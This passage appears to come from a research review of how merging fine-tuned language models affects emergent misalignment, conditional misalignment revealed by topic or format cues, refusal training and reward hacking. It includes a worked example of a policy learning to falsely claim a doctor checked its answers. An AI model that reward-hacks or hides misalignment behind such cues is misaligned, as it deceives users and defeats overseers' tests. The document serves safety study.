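The medical questions in this experiment are also the general questions moved to a hospital setting, such as what to do when bored there, rather than questions patients ask. They therefore don't show how long a specific habit, like telling people to double a missed dose, would last. A habit that was trained directly and repeatedly could well last longer.

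Diluting the harmful training data instead of the weights causes a related problem. In most accidental cases, bad examples make up a small part of a larger dataset, unlike the purely harmful data used to train Zhou and Rodolà's adapters. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate was 25% when a system prompt told the model to write its answers as Python strings, a format that resembles the training data. With the same prompt and only 20% insecure code in the mix, the rate was still 22%.

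The cue doesn't have to be technical. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for poisonous fish dishes and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when asked what to do when bored on a fishing trip. No weights were merged in these experiments, so they don't prove that misalignment is hidden in the same way in merged models. But they are a good reason to test a merged model with prompts that resemble each adapter's training data in subject and format.

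Even without such cues, the standard questions miss some kinds of misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and reported each change as a fraction of the room the model had to get worse:

shift = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before)/(1 − rate before)

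Models trained on insecure code averaged 0% misaligned answers on the standard eight questions, yet their discrimination shift was 0.18. Models trained on wrong mathematics also averaged 0%, with a deception shift of 0.31. The standard score tracked overall misalignment well (rank correlation 0.84), so it is useful for comparing mixing weights. But a merge that lowers broad misalignment to 1% on the standard questions could still leave some deception that those questions don't bring out.

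### When the partner's delta is much larger

People who merge adapters don't usually rescale the partner's delta to match the carrier's, so Zhou and Rodolà repeated the experiment on Llama without rescaling. With the mathematics adapter, broad misalignment again faded before narrow harm at all five mixing weights they tried. With the retrieval adapter, which was strongly aligned, a mixing weight of just 0.1 for the partner removed both traits completely.

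Dilution can't explain this, since the carrier kept 90% of its delta, and in the rescaled merges a carrier with that share kept more than three quarters of its broad misalignment. The retrieval adapter must have pushed the model's answers towards good behaviour. It could probably do so from a 10% share because of its size, since the same adapter caused only ordinary dilution once rescaled. A delta nine times as long as the carrier's contributes as much at a 10% share as the carrier's does at 90%.

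Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, show how much a difference in delta size can affect a merged model. They fine-tuned one copy of a small Gemma model to refuse adversarial requests and another to rate how harmful medical prompts are. The refusal model's delta was four to five times as large as the rating model's in every layer, and the two deltas were nearly orthogonal. When the two models were averaged with equal weights, the refusal rate fell only from 88% to 81%, while rating accuracy fell from 77% to 13%.

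Delta size did not fully explain that result. When Choudhary and colleagues trained the refusal model on much less data, which gave it far fewer large weight changes, the plain average still rated only 10.5% of prompts correctly. Some skills may need more of their delta than others. Still, comparing the lengths of the deltas before merging takes little compute and gives a better idea of each model's influence than the mixing weights do.

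### Whether the merge rule matters

Zhou and Rodolà also compared five merge rules. The table shows their results with the benign partner at a mixing weight of 0.25. Magnitude pruning deletes each delta's smallest entries before merging.

| Rule | Qwen, broad (%) | Qwen, narrow (%) | Llama, broad (%) | Llama, narrow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted average | 36 | 57 | 25 | 53 |
| DARE | 50 | 66 | 38 | 60 |
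| Magnitude pruning | 37 | 57 | 20 | 41 |
| TIES | 19 | 44 | 20 | 29 |
| DARE with TIES | 25 | 48 | 15 | 36 |

TIES removed more of both traits than plain averaging, and the difference was largest when the partner's share was small. At a mixing weight of 0.1 for the partner, Qwen kept 85% of each trait under plain averaging, but only 48% of the broad misalignment and 66% of the narrow harm under TIES. By 0.5, every merging rule had removed nearly all of both traits. Small differences in the table don't mean much, because these tests used 480 answers per setting, about a third as many as the main dilution tests.

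Cong and colleagues found the reverse with fingerprints, which TIES kept at mixing weights where plain averaging erased them. The relative size of the deltas could explain some of the disagreement between these studies, because TIES favours large entries. In Choudhary and colleagues' merges, the larger delta determined the sign in 73.5% of sign conflicts, and rating accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 12.7% for the plain average. Zhou and Rodolà's deltas were matched in size, so neither had this advantage.

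*SafeMERGE* (2025), which merges selected layers to protect a model's safety training, also reports inconsistent results with TIES. TIES improved safety in one test, but in the others it made the models worse at their tasks and sometimes more harmful. So it may remove either more or less of an unwanted trait than plain averaging, and it is hard to know which in advance. Giving the suspect adapter a smaller weight in the merge weakens the trait more dependably, at least when the deltas are about the same size.

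### Which weights carry the two traits

One possible explanation for the gap is that broad misalignment depends on many small weight changes, which merging overwhelms more easily. Zhou and Rodolà tested this on unmerged adapters by keeping either the largest 25% of the entries in an adapter's delta or a random 25%. With the largest entries, Qwen kept 74% of its broad misalignment and 86% of its narrow harm, and Llama kept 57% and 80%. With random entries, almost none of either trait remained. Deleting the small entries of a suspicious adapter would therefore leave most of both traits in place.

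They conclude that the delta's direction matters, not its size, so a merge destroys the traits by changing that direction. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the two versions keep the same number of entries but very different amounts of the delta. If the entries followed a normal distribution, the largest quarter would hold about 72% of the delta's squared length, whereas a random quarter would hold 25%. Zhou and Rodolà also ran a control in which they only scaled the delta down, and this weakened the traits as the merges did, so shrinking the delta seems to be enough.

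The results for random deletion fit this reading. Keeping a random 75% of the delta's entries preserves, on average, three quarters of its effect, so it should behave like a merge that gives the carrier a mixing weight of 0.75. On Llama's medical adapter, that merge, with random weights as the partner, left 36% of the broad misalignment and 56% of the narrow harm, while keeping a random 75% of the entries left 36% and 59%. DARE, which scales up the entries it keeps, preserved both traits about as well as plain averaging, or better.

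Zhou and Rodolà argue that narrow harm lasts longer because the delta encodes it redundantly, so other copies remain when some entries are lost. They kept random subsets of the entries, of various sizes, and narrow harm survived better than broad misalignment in all 30 comparisons. With 60% of the entries, Qwen kept about 30% of its narrow harm and no more than about 10% of its broad misalignment. But those figures are close to the 37% and 10% that remained when a benign partner reduced the carrier's share to 0.6. If deleting random entries is mostly another way of shrinking the delta, the test confirms that narrow harm lasts longer but doesn't show that redundancy is the reason.

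A simpler possibility is that the narrow habit starts out stronger. On the same logistic curve, suppose the base model scores −6 for both traits, so it almost never shows either, while the carrier shows broad misalignment 30% of the time and narrow harm 90% of the time. If merging leaves 60% of the delta, the rates fall to 5% and 25%. The merged model then retains 17% of the broad trait's rate and 28% of the narrow one's, even though both traits lost the same share of their score increase.

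There is independent evidence that misalignment is strongest close to the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from a harmful training set, using the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The further a prompt was from the training set, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. On this view, narrow and broad misalignment are a single effect that weakens with distance from the training data, and dilution removes broad misalignment first because it was weaker to begin with. Redundancy could still be part of the explanation.

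### Behaviour that neither parent has

A merge might also create something that neither parent had. Zhou and Rodolà tested this with activation oracles, which are adapters that let a model read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. One parent had been trained to classify that activity, and the other to answer questions about the system prompt behind it. A third oracle had been trained on both tasks together. None of the oracles had practised the test task, which was to discover a secret word that another model had been trained to conceal.

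The jointly trained oracle found the word 23.7% of the time, while neither parent exceeded 9.5%. Merges of the parents scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. On classification, one parent already matched the joint oracle, and the best merge kept 84% of the joint oracle's ability.

To see what the merges lacked, Zhou and Rodolà looked for the numbers α and β that bring a combination of the parents' deltas as close as possible to the joint one, by minimising

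‖δ_joint − αδ₁ − βδ₂‖²

The best combination accounted for only 37% of the joint delta's squared length on one base model and 30% on another. Allowing different coefficients for each part of the network raised this to 40% and 33%. The part that no combination could reproduce scored 0% when applied to the base model alone. Gradually adding it to the best combination raised accuracy almost linearly from 9.7% to 23.7%.

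This is good evidence that merging does not recreate everything joint training would produce, but much weaker evidence that a merge can't create new behaviour. The geometry shows that combining the parents can't reproduce this particular joint delta, but other weights that merging can reach might have the same ability. The best merge scored about three points higher than either parent. As the threshold example showed, adding deltas at full strength can also push a score over a threshold that neither parent crossed. Anyone who merges two adapters that both pass a safety test still needs to test the result.

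Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, made a similar comparison with harmful training data. Adding four adapters, each trained on bad data from a different field, raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 115.6. Training one adapter on all four fields raised it by 128.2. However, training on harmless data from four fields raised it by 115.2, so most of the increase has little to do with misalignment. When Nadaf also accounted for the log-probability of aligned answers, the added adapters came out more misaligned than the jointly trained one.

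### Why separately trained adapters share the trait

Merging two misaligned adapters preserves broad misalignment because both have it, but this doesn't explain why bad medical advice and risky financial advice produce the same trait. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues extracted a "misalignment direction" from the activations of one fine-tuned model. Removing this direction also suppressed misaligned behaviour in models fine-tuned on other datasets. The original model used nine very small adapters, of which six contributed to general misalignment and two only to misalignment in the field of the training data. The narrow harm may therefore have a partly separate mechanism, which would help it persist when the broad trait is lost.

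Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components in three fine-tunes of a smaller Qwen model, trained on medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads, units that move information between positions in a text, by how far each pushed the model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing a model's own top five with the original model's versions cut its misalignment rate from 39% to 23% (medical), 51% to 13% (financial) and 42% to 11% (sports). Transplanting the three shared heads' activity from one model into another recovered 59% to 119% of its usual effect. The replacement and transplant tests used only nine prompts, so these percentages are rough.

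Nadaf's work suggests that the common element is already present before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same answers under two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and recorded how the model's internal activity differed. The difference lay in much the same few directions across four unrelated fields, including code. The overlap was 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 expected by chance.

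Nadaf then blocked these directions while fine-tuning the model on harmful data, and the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to a model with no harmful fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45% of the time. Nadaf also found that three public adapters, trained on the same three kinds of bad advice, shifted the model's activity in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random adapters. The results come from a single model. Blocking the directions also removed the narrow harm, so it may have stopped the model from playing any bad character.

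If this account is right, the base model already represents what a reckless speaker is like, and training on different kinds of bad advice pushes it towards that same speaker. People who merge fine-tunes of one base model then can't assume that the fine-tunes have different faults just because their training sets were unrelated.

Misaligned fine-tunes don't always share a direction, though. Li and colleagues extracted misalignment directions from fine-tunes of Olmo 3.1 32B. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, whereas removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. Data format explains some of the difference. In a Qwen model, training on the same medical advice rewritten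 as code produced a direction with a similarity of 0.46 to the original medical direction.

Medical and financial advice are therefore a favourable pair for finding a shared trait. Zhou and Rodolà did not merge a medical adapter with an insecure-code one. Both adapters would push the model towards misaligned answers to general questions, so by the simple argument from averaged scores, the merged model should stay misaligned. But if the two adapters work through different internal directions, they could interfere with each other.

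How much this matters for a merge also depends on the base model, because some models barely develop the trait. Domingues and colleagues measured an average shift across all behaviours and datasets of 0.31 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.08 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The last two are the newest models they tested. Qwen3.8's result may partly reflect its unusual architecture, since the adapters could change the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Gemma 4 had a low average shift, but its deception shift was 0.43, about the same as Llama's.

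## Safety training lost and restored when released models are merged

Refusing harmful requests is learned in training, so averaging can weaken it like other learned behaviours. Developers usually train refusals into the chat version of a model. Other people then merge that chat model with specialists that refuse less often, either because the specialists never learned to refuse or because later fine-tuning weakened the habit. In such a merge, the chat model carries the wanted behaviour, and the goal is to keep as much of it as possible.

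### Merging a chat model with a less careful specialist

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested how merging affects safety in two pairs of models. They merged Mistral 7B Instruct with MAmmoTH-2, a science and mathematics model, and Llama 3 8B Instruct with OpenBioLLM, a biomedical model. They gave each merged model 1,733 harmful prompts and counted the safe answers using a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2.

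Besides TIES, they used SLERP and LM-Cocktail. SLERP moves from one set of weights to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. LM-Cocktail takes a weighted average in which models that do better on sample questions count for more. For TIES and SLERP, they tried a grid of settings and kept the setting with the best accuracy in the specialist's field. They also used EvoMM, an automatic search that tries random mixing weights, keeps the best, tries new ones close to those, and repeats.

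| Model | Mistral pair, safe answers (%) | Mistral pair, accuracy (%) | Llama pair, safe answers (%) | Llama pair, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 91.5 | 49.6 | 97.9 | 68.9 |
| Specialist alone | 64.8 | 53.1 | 48.3 | 71.8 |
| TIES, grid of settings | 72.7 | 53.7 | 89.3 | 74.1 |
| SLERP, grid of settings | 75.1 | 53.7 | 82.3 | 74.1 |
| LM-Cocktail, task data | 72.5 | 53.3 | 92.6 | 74.1 |
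| TIES with EvoMM, task data | 61.6 | 52.0 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| TIES with EvoMM, task and safety data | 78.1 | 54.2 | 96.0 | 73.6 |

TIES with the grid kept 30% of the chat model's safety advantage over the specialist in the Mistral pair and 83% in the Llama pair. The paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", fits the Mistral pair better, even though the Llama pair had the less safe specialist. Automatic search on task data did worse, and in the Mistral pair it produced a model that was less safe than either parent and less accurate than the specialist.

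To fix this, Hammoud and colleagues treat refusal as one more skill that the search has to preserve. An uncensored model writes harmful questions, the parents answer them, and Llama Guard 2 picks out the refusals. Each specialist also writes and answers questions in its own field. The search then looks for mixing weights that make this sum small:

loss on refusals + α · loss on specialist answers

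With α = 0.3 and 1,000 questions of each kind, the share of safe answers rose to 78.1% and 96.0%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Raising α to 1, which gives the specialist answers more influence, lowered the share to 88.9% in the Llama pair and didn't improve accuracy.

Part of the gain may come from correcting a poor search. Replacing the model-written questions with real benchmark questions improved the search without safety data from 79.8% to 89.7%. The remedy also needs at least one parent that refuses reliably. In the Mistral pair, the best merge was still 13 points less safe than the chat model.

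A merge of Mistral, WizardMath and MAmmoTH-2 lost more safety. Separately, the three models gave safe answers to 91.6%, 80.0% and 65.0% of the prompts. When merged using only task data, TIES with EvoMM scored 49.1% and LM-Cocktail's weighted average scored 62.3%. Both scores are lower than that of the least safe parent, which violates the inequality Zaman and colleagues proposed. Adding safety data raised the TIES score to 76.6%, but raised the weighted average's score by only 3 points, to 65.3%.

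Averaged scores can explain how a merged model ends up less safe than all its parents. Suppose a model refuses a prompt when an internal score is above 0, and three models are given the same three harmful prompts. Each model narrowly refuses two of them, with a score of +1, and firmly complies with the third, with a score of −5. If each model complies with a different prompt, the mean score on every prompt is (1 + 1 − 5)/3 = −1, so the average refuses none of the prompts even though each parent refuses two.

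### Averaging a fine-tuned model with the chat model it came from

The same arithmetic can restore refusals. Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data often makes it refuse less. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) average the fine-tuned model with the original chat model. The chat model is the base here, so merging keeps its refusals in full. Lowering λ, the fine-tuned model's mixing weight, reduces both the damage from fine-tuning and the new skill, so the method helps only if the damage shrinks more than the skill.

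Farn and colleagues fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B on four tasks, three times each, using LoRA. They chose λ using only task performance on held-out data. They measured safety with two collections of openly harmful requests and used a classifier to judge the answers. The table gives the Llama 3 results on the harder collection, HEx-PHI, where the original chat model gave harmful answers 1.2% of the time.

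| Task | Task score, fine-tuned | Task score, averaged | Harmful answers, fine-tuned (%) | Harmful answers, averaged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 67.8 | 69.2 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Medical assistance | 0.571 | 0.574 | 38.9 | 4.1 |
| Code | 74.2 | 75.3 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Tool use | 0.899 | 0.927 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

After medical fine-tuning, averaging removed more than 90% of the increase in harmful answers and kept all of the improvement on the task. Across the three models and four tasks, harmful answers on HEx-PHI fell in ten of twelve cases and rose slightly in two. The task score rose in nine cases and fell slightly in three. In most of these cases, then, it took a larger share of the delta to lose refusals than to gain the new skill.

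Averaging can only restore the safety that the chat model had. Qwen2.5 gave harmful answers to 9.1% of the HEx-PHI requests before any fine-tuning, and its averaged versions gave them to between 7.9% and 12.3%. Farn and colleagues point out that averaging may also pass on any biases left in the chat model.

The merge rule seemed to matter a lot in one case. On Llama 3's medical task, the rate of harmful answers was 24.3% with SLERP and 23.4% with DARE, compared with 4.1% with the plain weighted average. But λ was chosen separately for each rule, based on task performance, so SLERP and DARE may have had higher rates simply because they gave the fine-tuned model more weight.

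These tests are also poor at detecting mistakes in the fine-tuning data. The medical score measures how closely an answer resembles a real doctor's, and the safety tests use requests that a model should refuse. If the clinic's fifth download had learned to recommend double doses, averaging it with its chat model might leave that advice in place without changing either score much.

### Merging only some of the layers

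*SafeMERGE* tries to protect the new skill by changing only the layers where fine-tuning seems to have damaged safety. It works like this:

1. Fine-tune the chat model on the task with LoRA. This gives an update ΔW_f for each weight matrix that has an adapter.
2. Train a second adapter on harmful prompts paired with safe answers, which gives an update ΔW_s for each of the same matrices.
3. Subtract the raw pre-trained model's weights from the chat model's. The difference, V = W_chat − W_pretrained, stands for what safety training changed in that matrix.
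4. Compute C = VVᵀ/‖V‖ and multiply the task update by it. The product CΔW_f emphasises the parts of the update that lie in directions where V is large.
5. Measure the cosine similarity between the task update before and after this step, ρ = cos(ΔW_f, CΔW_f).
6. If ρ is at or above a threshold τ, leave the task update alone. If ρ is below τ, replace it with αΔW_f + (1 − α)ΔW_s.

Suppose chat training moved a layer in only one direction, and the task update has a component of 4 in that direction and 3 at right angles to it. Step 4 keeps only the first component, so the cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. This is above τ = 0.7, so the layer stays as it is. If the components were 3 and 4 instead, the cosine would be 0.6, below τ, and the method would merge the layer.

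A component of −4, which would undo the chat training, also gives a cosine of 0.8. The formula can't produce a negative ρ, because the inner product of ΔW_f and CΔW_f is proportional to ‖VᵀΔW_f‖², which is never negative. *SafeMERGE* describes low-scoring updates as orthogonal or opposed to the safety direction, but this test can't detect opposition. It measures how much fine-tuning moved a layer along the directions that chat training used, whether the move added to that training or reversed it. V also contains everything else that chat training taught, such as following instructions.

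The method still worked well in practice. The table shows harmful answers on DirectHarm, a set of harmful prompts, for models fine-tuned on school mathematics.

| Model | Harmful, chat model (%) | Harmful, fine-tuned (%) | Harmful, after SafeMERGE (%) | Accuracy, fine-tuned (%) | Accuracy, after SafeMERGE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 27.4 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
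| Qwen2 7B | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 | 77.0 | 78.4 |

Results on biomedical questions were similar. The method merged 28 of 64 matrices in Llama 2, 29 of 64 in Llama 3.1 and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models, giving the task update a weight of 0.7 or 0.8 in each merge. Merging as few as eight matrices substantially reduced harmful answers. Raising the threshold made models safer but less accurate.

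Three of the four models ended up safer than the chat models they came from, probably because the second adapter adds new safety training. Averaging with the chat model would be unlikely to achieve this. On Llama 3.1, the second adapter alone lowered harmful answers from 11.3% to as little as 6.3%. Mixing 2,500 safety examples into the mathematics data, without merging, gave 77.4% accuracy and 12.5% harmful answers, compared with 28.3% for the fine-tuned model. Most of the improvement is therefore possible without choosing layers. The thresholds also seem to have been chosen using the same mathematics and DirectHarm scores that appear in the results, so a new user would probably do slightly worse.

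*SafeMERGE* reports that the method of Farn and colleagues lowers accuracy much more, to 65.7% on mathematics for Qwen2.5. However, the formula it gives for this comparison is θ_fine-tuned + 0.5·θ_chat. This isn't a weighted average, because the coefficients sum to 1.5 instead of 1, so the comparison is poor evidence against averaging a fine-tuned model with its chat model.

### Adding safety training at full strength

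A specialist may also lack refusals because its makers started from a raw pre-trained model and never trained it to refuse. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, propose a method for this case called MergeAlign. It adds the specialist's delta and the chat model's delta to the raw model they share:

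θ₀ + δ_specialist + δ_chat

This is task arithmetic with a scale of 1, so neither delta shrinks. The result equals the chat model plus everything the specialist learned.

They applied it to medical and financial versions of Llama 3 8B. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to 659 adversarial prompts, and their mean accuracy on five tests in each field.

| Model | Medicine, harmful (%) | Medicine, accuracy (%) | Finance, harmful (%) | Finance, accuracy (%) |
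|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 1.2 | 58.1 | 1.2 | 70.8 |
| Specialist | 70.3 | 61.4 | 47.1 | 74.5 |
| MergeAlign | 1.7 | 61.3 | 2.1 | 74.1 |
| SLERP | 7.7 | 62.2 | 7.6 | 73.2 |

MergeAlign kept nearly all the refusals and nearly all the average accuracy, but it did lose accuracy on some individual tests. Accuracy on ConvFinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, fell from 74.4% to 67.6%, while the score on a test of sentiment in financial news rose from 65.6% to 74.3%.

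When Thakkar and colleagues gave the deltas weights below 1, performance dropped. They suggest that interference between parameters caused this, but diluting the deltas would have the same effect. Dilution could also explain why SLERP, which interpolates between the two models, left more harmful answers. MergeAlign's success is therefore not evidence that averaging preserves refusals.

Adding deltas at full strength doesn't always work either. It made a Qwen2.5 coding model safer and hardly affected its coding, but it made a Qwen2.5 mathematics model less safe and worse at mathematics. Thakkar and colleagues think mathematical reasoning may be unusually sensitive to changes in the weights.

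### Merging models or mixing their training data

A developer who has the training data can combine the data instead of the models. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches for making a model helpful, honest and harmless at once. They sorted ten datasets of preferred and rejected answers into five groups, according to which of the three qualities the labels reward. They then trained single models on mixtures of all the data, and separately trained one model on each group and merged the five.

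Their overall score is the mean percentage gain on the three qualities, relative to the chat model they started from.

| Method | Gain on Llama 3 8B (%) | Gain on Mistral 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weight averaging | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Best data mixture | 10.2 | 1.5 |
| Best merge rule (RESM) | 15.0 | 3.4 |

RESM is their own merge rule, which breaks each delta into its main directions and reweights them before adding them together. Plain averaging did worse than the best data mixture on both models. (The Llama 3 figure for the mixture looks slightly too high. Its harmlessness score should be the mean of 92.1 and 50.1, which is 71.1, but the paper gives 73.2. With 71.1, the overall gain would be 9.0%.)

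The harmlessness score combines Salad-Bench, which measures whether a model answers harmful requests safely, and OR-Bench, which measures whether it avoids refusing harmless ones. On Llama 3, RESM raised the OR-Bench score from 27.0 to 69.3 but lowered the Salad-Bench score from 91.2 to 89.9. Harmlessness contributed 11.6 points of the 15-point overall gain, so most of the gain came from the model refusing harmless requests less often. The best data mixture raised the Salad-Bench score to 92.1.

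On Mistral, RESM improved scores on both tests, raising Salad-Bench from 78.1 to 84.3, compared with 81.9 for the best data mixture. Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is a good alternative to mixing data. That seems fair for the elaborate merge rules, but their results for plain averaging favour mixing data. For a developer worried mainly about harmful answers, neither approach is clearly better.

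### Merging back towards the base model

Merging a chat model with the raw model it came from dilutes all of its chat training, but it can also reduce overconfidence. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found that chat training makes models badly overconfident. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the raw version of Gemma 3 12B, 0.53 for the chat version and 0.27 for an equal merge of the two. The merged model also answered 44.1% of the questions correctly, more than either the raw model (42.4%) or the chat model (39.8%).

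They then measured safety at different mixing weights. ToxiGen is a hate speech test on which a higher score is safer. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out attacks, so a lower score is safer. The table also shows how often the Gemma merges followed explicit instructions in a separate test.

| Chat model's mixing weight | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Gemma, instructions followed (%) | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
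|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 35.5 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (chat model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

WMDP scores stayed nearly flat, but ToxiGen scores fell steeply. When the chat model's share was 0.9, the Gemma merge kept only about a third of the ToxiGen improvement from chat training, and the Qwen merge kept none. The same Gemma merge kept 98% of the improvement in following instructions.

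The drop may overstate the danger, because the test may not measure harmful output. Gemma's score stays within a tenth of a point of 43.2 until the chat model's share passes 0.5, as one would expect if those models gave the same answer to every question. ToxiGen is a dataset for detecting hate speech, and common testing software uses it to test whether a model can tell if a statement is hateful. The scores may therefore reflect how well a model recognises hate speech more than how readily the model produces it. None of these tests counts refusals.

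Hu and colleagues argue that any merge of this kind is inherently at least as safe as the raw model, and that it adds no new risk because the raw model is already public. Their table doesn't support the first claim. Every Qwen merge scored below the raw model on ToxiGen, and every Gemma merge scored above both parents on WMDP. The differences are only 1 to 3 points, and the table gives no error margins, so they may be partly noise. But averaging doesn't guarantee that a merge will score between its parents, as the three-model merge by Hammoud and colleagues shows.

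Risk also depends on how useful a model is to someone who wants to cause harm. The raw Gemma model followed 19% of instructions, and the merge with a chat share of 0.9 followed 76%. A merge that no longer refuses harmful requests but still follows instructions could be more dangerous than a raw model that rarely follows them.

The argument about public weights is stronger. Anyone who can download both models can merge them without a graphics processor, so publishing the merge gives a malicious user little. But a company that replaces its chat model with a better-calibrated merge should compare the two, since its customers were using the chat model before. Hu and colleagues call for thorough safety testing before anyone deploys such a merge.

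### Public merges and developers' own averages

People already publish merged models that no one has tested for safety. Hammoud and colleagues examined one on Hugging Face, mistral-megamerge-dare-7b, which combines seven public models using DARE and had been downloaded more than 3,000 times by June 2024. The seven parents gave safe answers to between 61.8% and 93.0% of harmful prompts, with a mean of 77.5%. The merged model gave safe answers to 53.0%, lower than any parent, even though three of the parents scored above 91%. This is a single merge, picked to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such losses are.

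The large study by Hitit and colleagues comes closest to a survey of what happens when people merge whatever models are available. For each base model, they merged public fine-tunes with overlapping or conflicting aims, in 76 combinations of two to twelve. But they were studying ability, and none of their 16 benchmarks tests refusals or harmful output. The nearest is TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Two others use medical exam questions, which would reveal the clinic's dosing advice only if a question asked about missed doses.

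That leaves a gap, because task arithmetic, the only rule that reliably helped in these merges, adds every delta in full. If several of twelve deltas each weaken refusals slightly, their sum could weaken them substantially.

Developers who average their own models, as in *Limite 1B* and *A.X K2 Technical Report*, also justify the practice on grounds of ability or robustness. Hitit and colleagues cite work by the language-model company Cohere in which merged models kept much of each parent's ability in its own field but didn't exceed it. None of these results measures whether the merged models inherited unwanted behaviour from their parents.

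A good safety score for the finished model wouldn't show how averaging affected safety either. The parents might have been just as safe, averaging might have removed a fault that only one of them had, or later training might have repaired damage that averaging caused. To tell these possibilities apart, a developer would have to run the same harmful prompts on every parent and on the average, as Hammoud and colleagues did for the public merge, and publish the mixing weights.

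## Reward models: averaging and ensembling under optimisation pressure

All the tests so far used inputs that researchers chose in advance. If a merged model misbehaved on one input in ten thousand, those tests would probably have missed it, and often it wouldn't have mattered much. Reward models are a harder case because the training that uses them searches for such inputs.

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning a language model on pairs of answers, where a person or another model has marked the better answer in each pair. Training fits the score r so that

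P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic curve. Developers then use the reward model in one of two ways. In best-of-n reranking, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the language model (now called the policy) writes answers, and training changes its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

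A reward model's score is only an estimate of what people want, so some bad answers score well. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting these errors rather than by giving better answers. Typically the score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers levels off and then falls.

### How optimisation finds an error

To limit reward hacking, developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. They measure the move by the KL divergence, which is zero if every answer is as likely as it was before training, and multiply it by a strength λ. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, build on a known formula for the policy that strikes the best balance between score and penalty:

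new probability of answer y ∝ (old probability of y) · exp(r(y)/λ)

Suppose the clinic trains its own assistant with a reward model that gives 2 to any answer containing the false claim that a doctor has checked it, and 0 to every other answer. Before training, the assistant makes this claim once in 10,000 answers. With λ = 0.2, the formula multiplies the odds of the claim by exp(10), or about 22,000, so the trained assistant makes it in 69% of its answers.

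Now suppose the clinic averages the scores of five reward models instead.

| Reward models with the error | Penalty strength λ | Answers with the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.2 | 69% |
| 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.07% |
| 1 of 5 | 0.04 | 69% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2 | 69% |

Averaging five reward models almost eliminates the effect of an error that only one of them has, but making the penalty five times weaker restores the full effect. If all five have the error, averaging doesn't reduce its effect. A real policy also has many errors to exploit, and once averaging has shrunk the unshared ones, exploiting the shared ones is likely to increase the reward most.

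### Varying the pretraining as well as the fine-tuning

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much the source of the reward models matters. They pretrained T5, an older language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, acting as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay true to their source.

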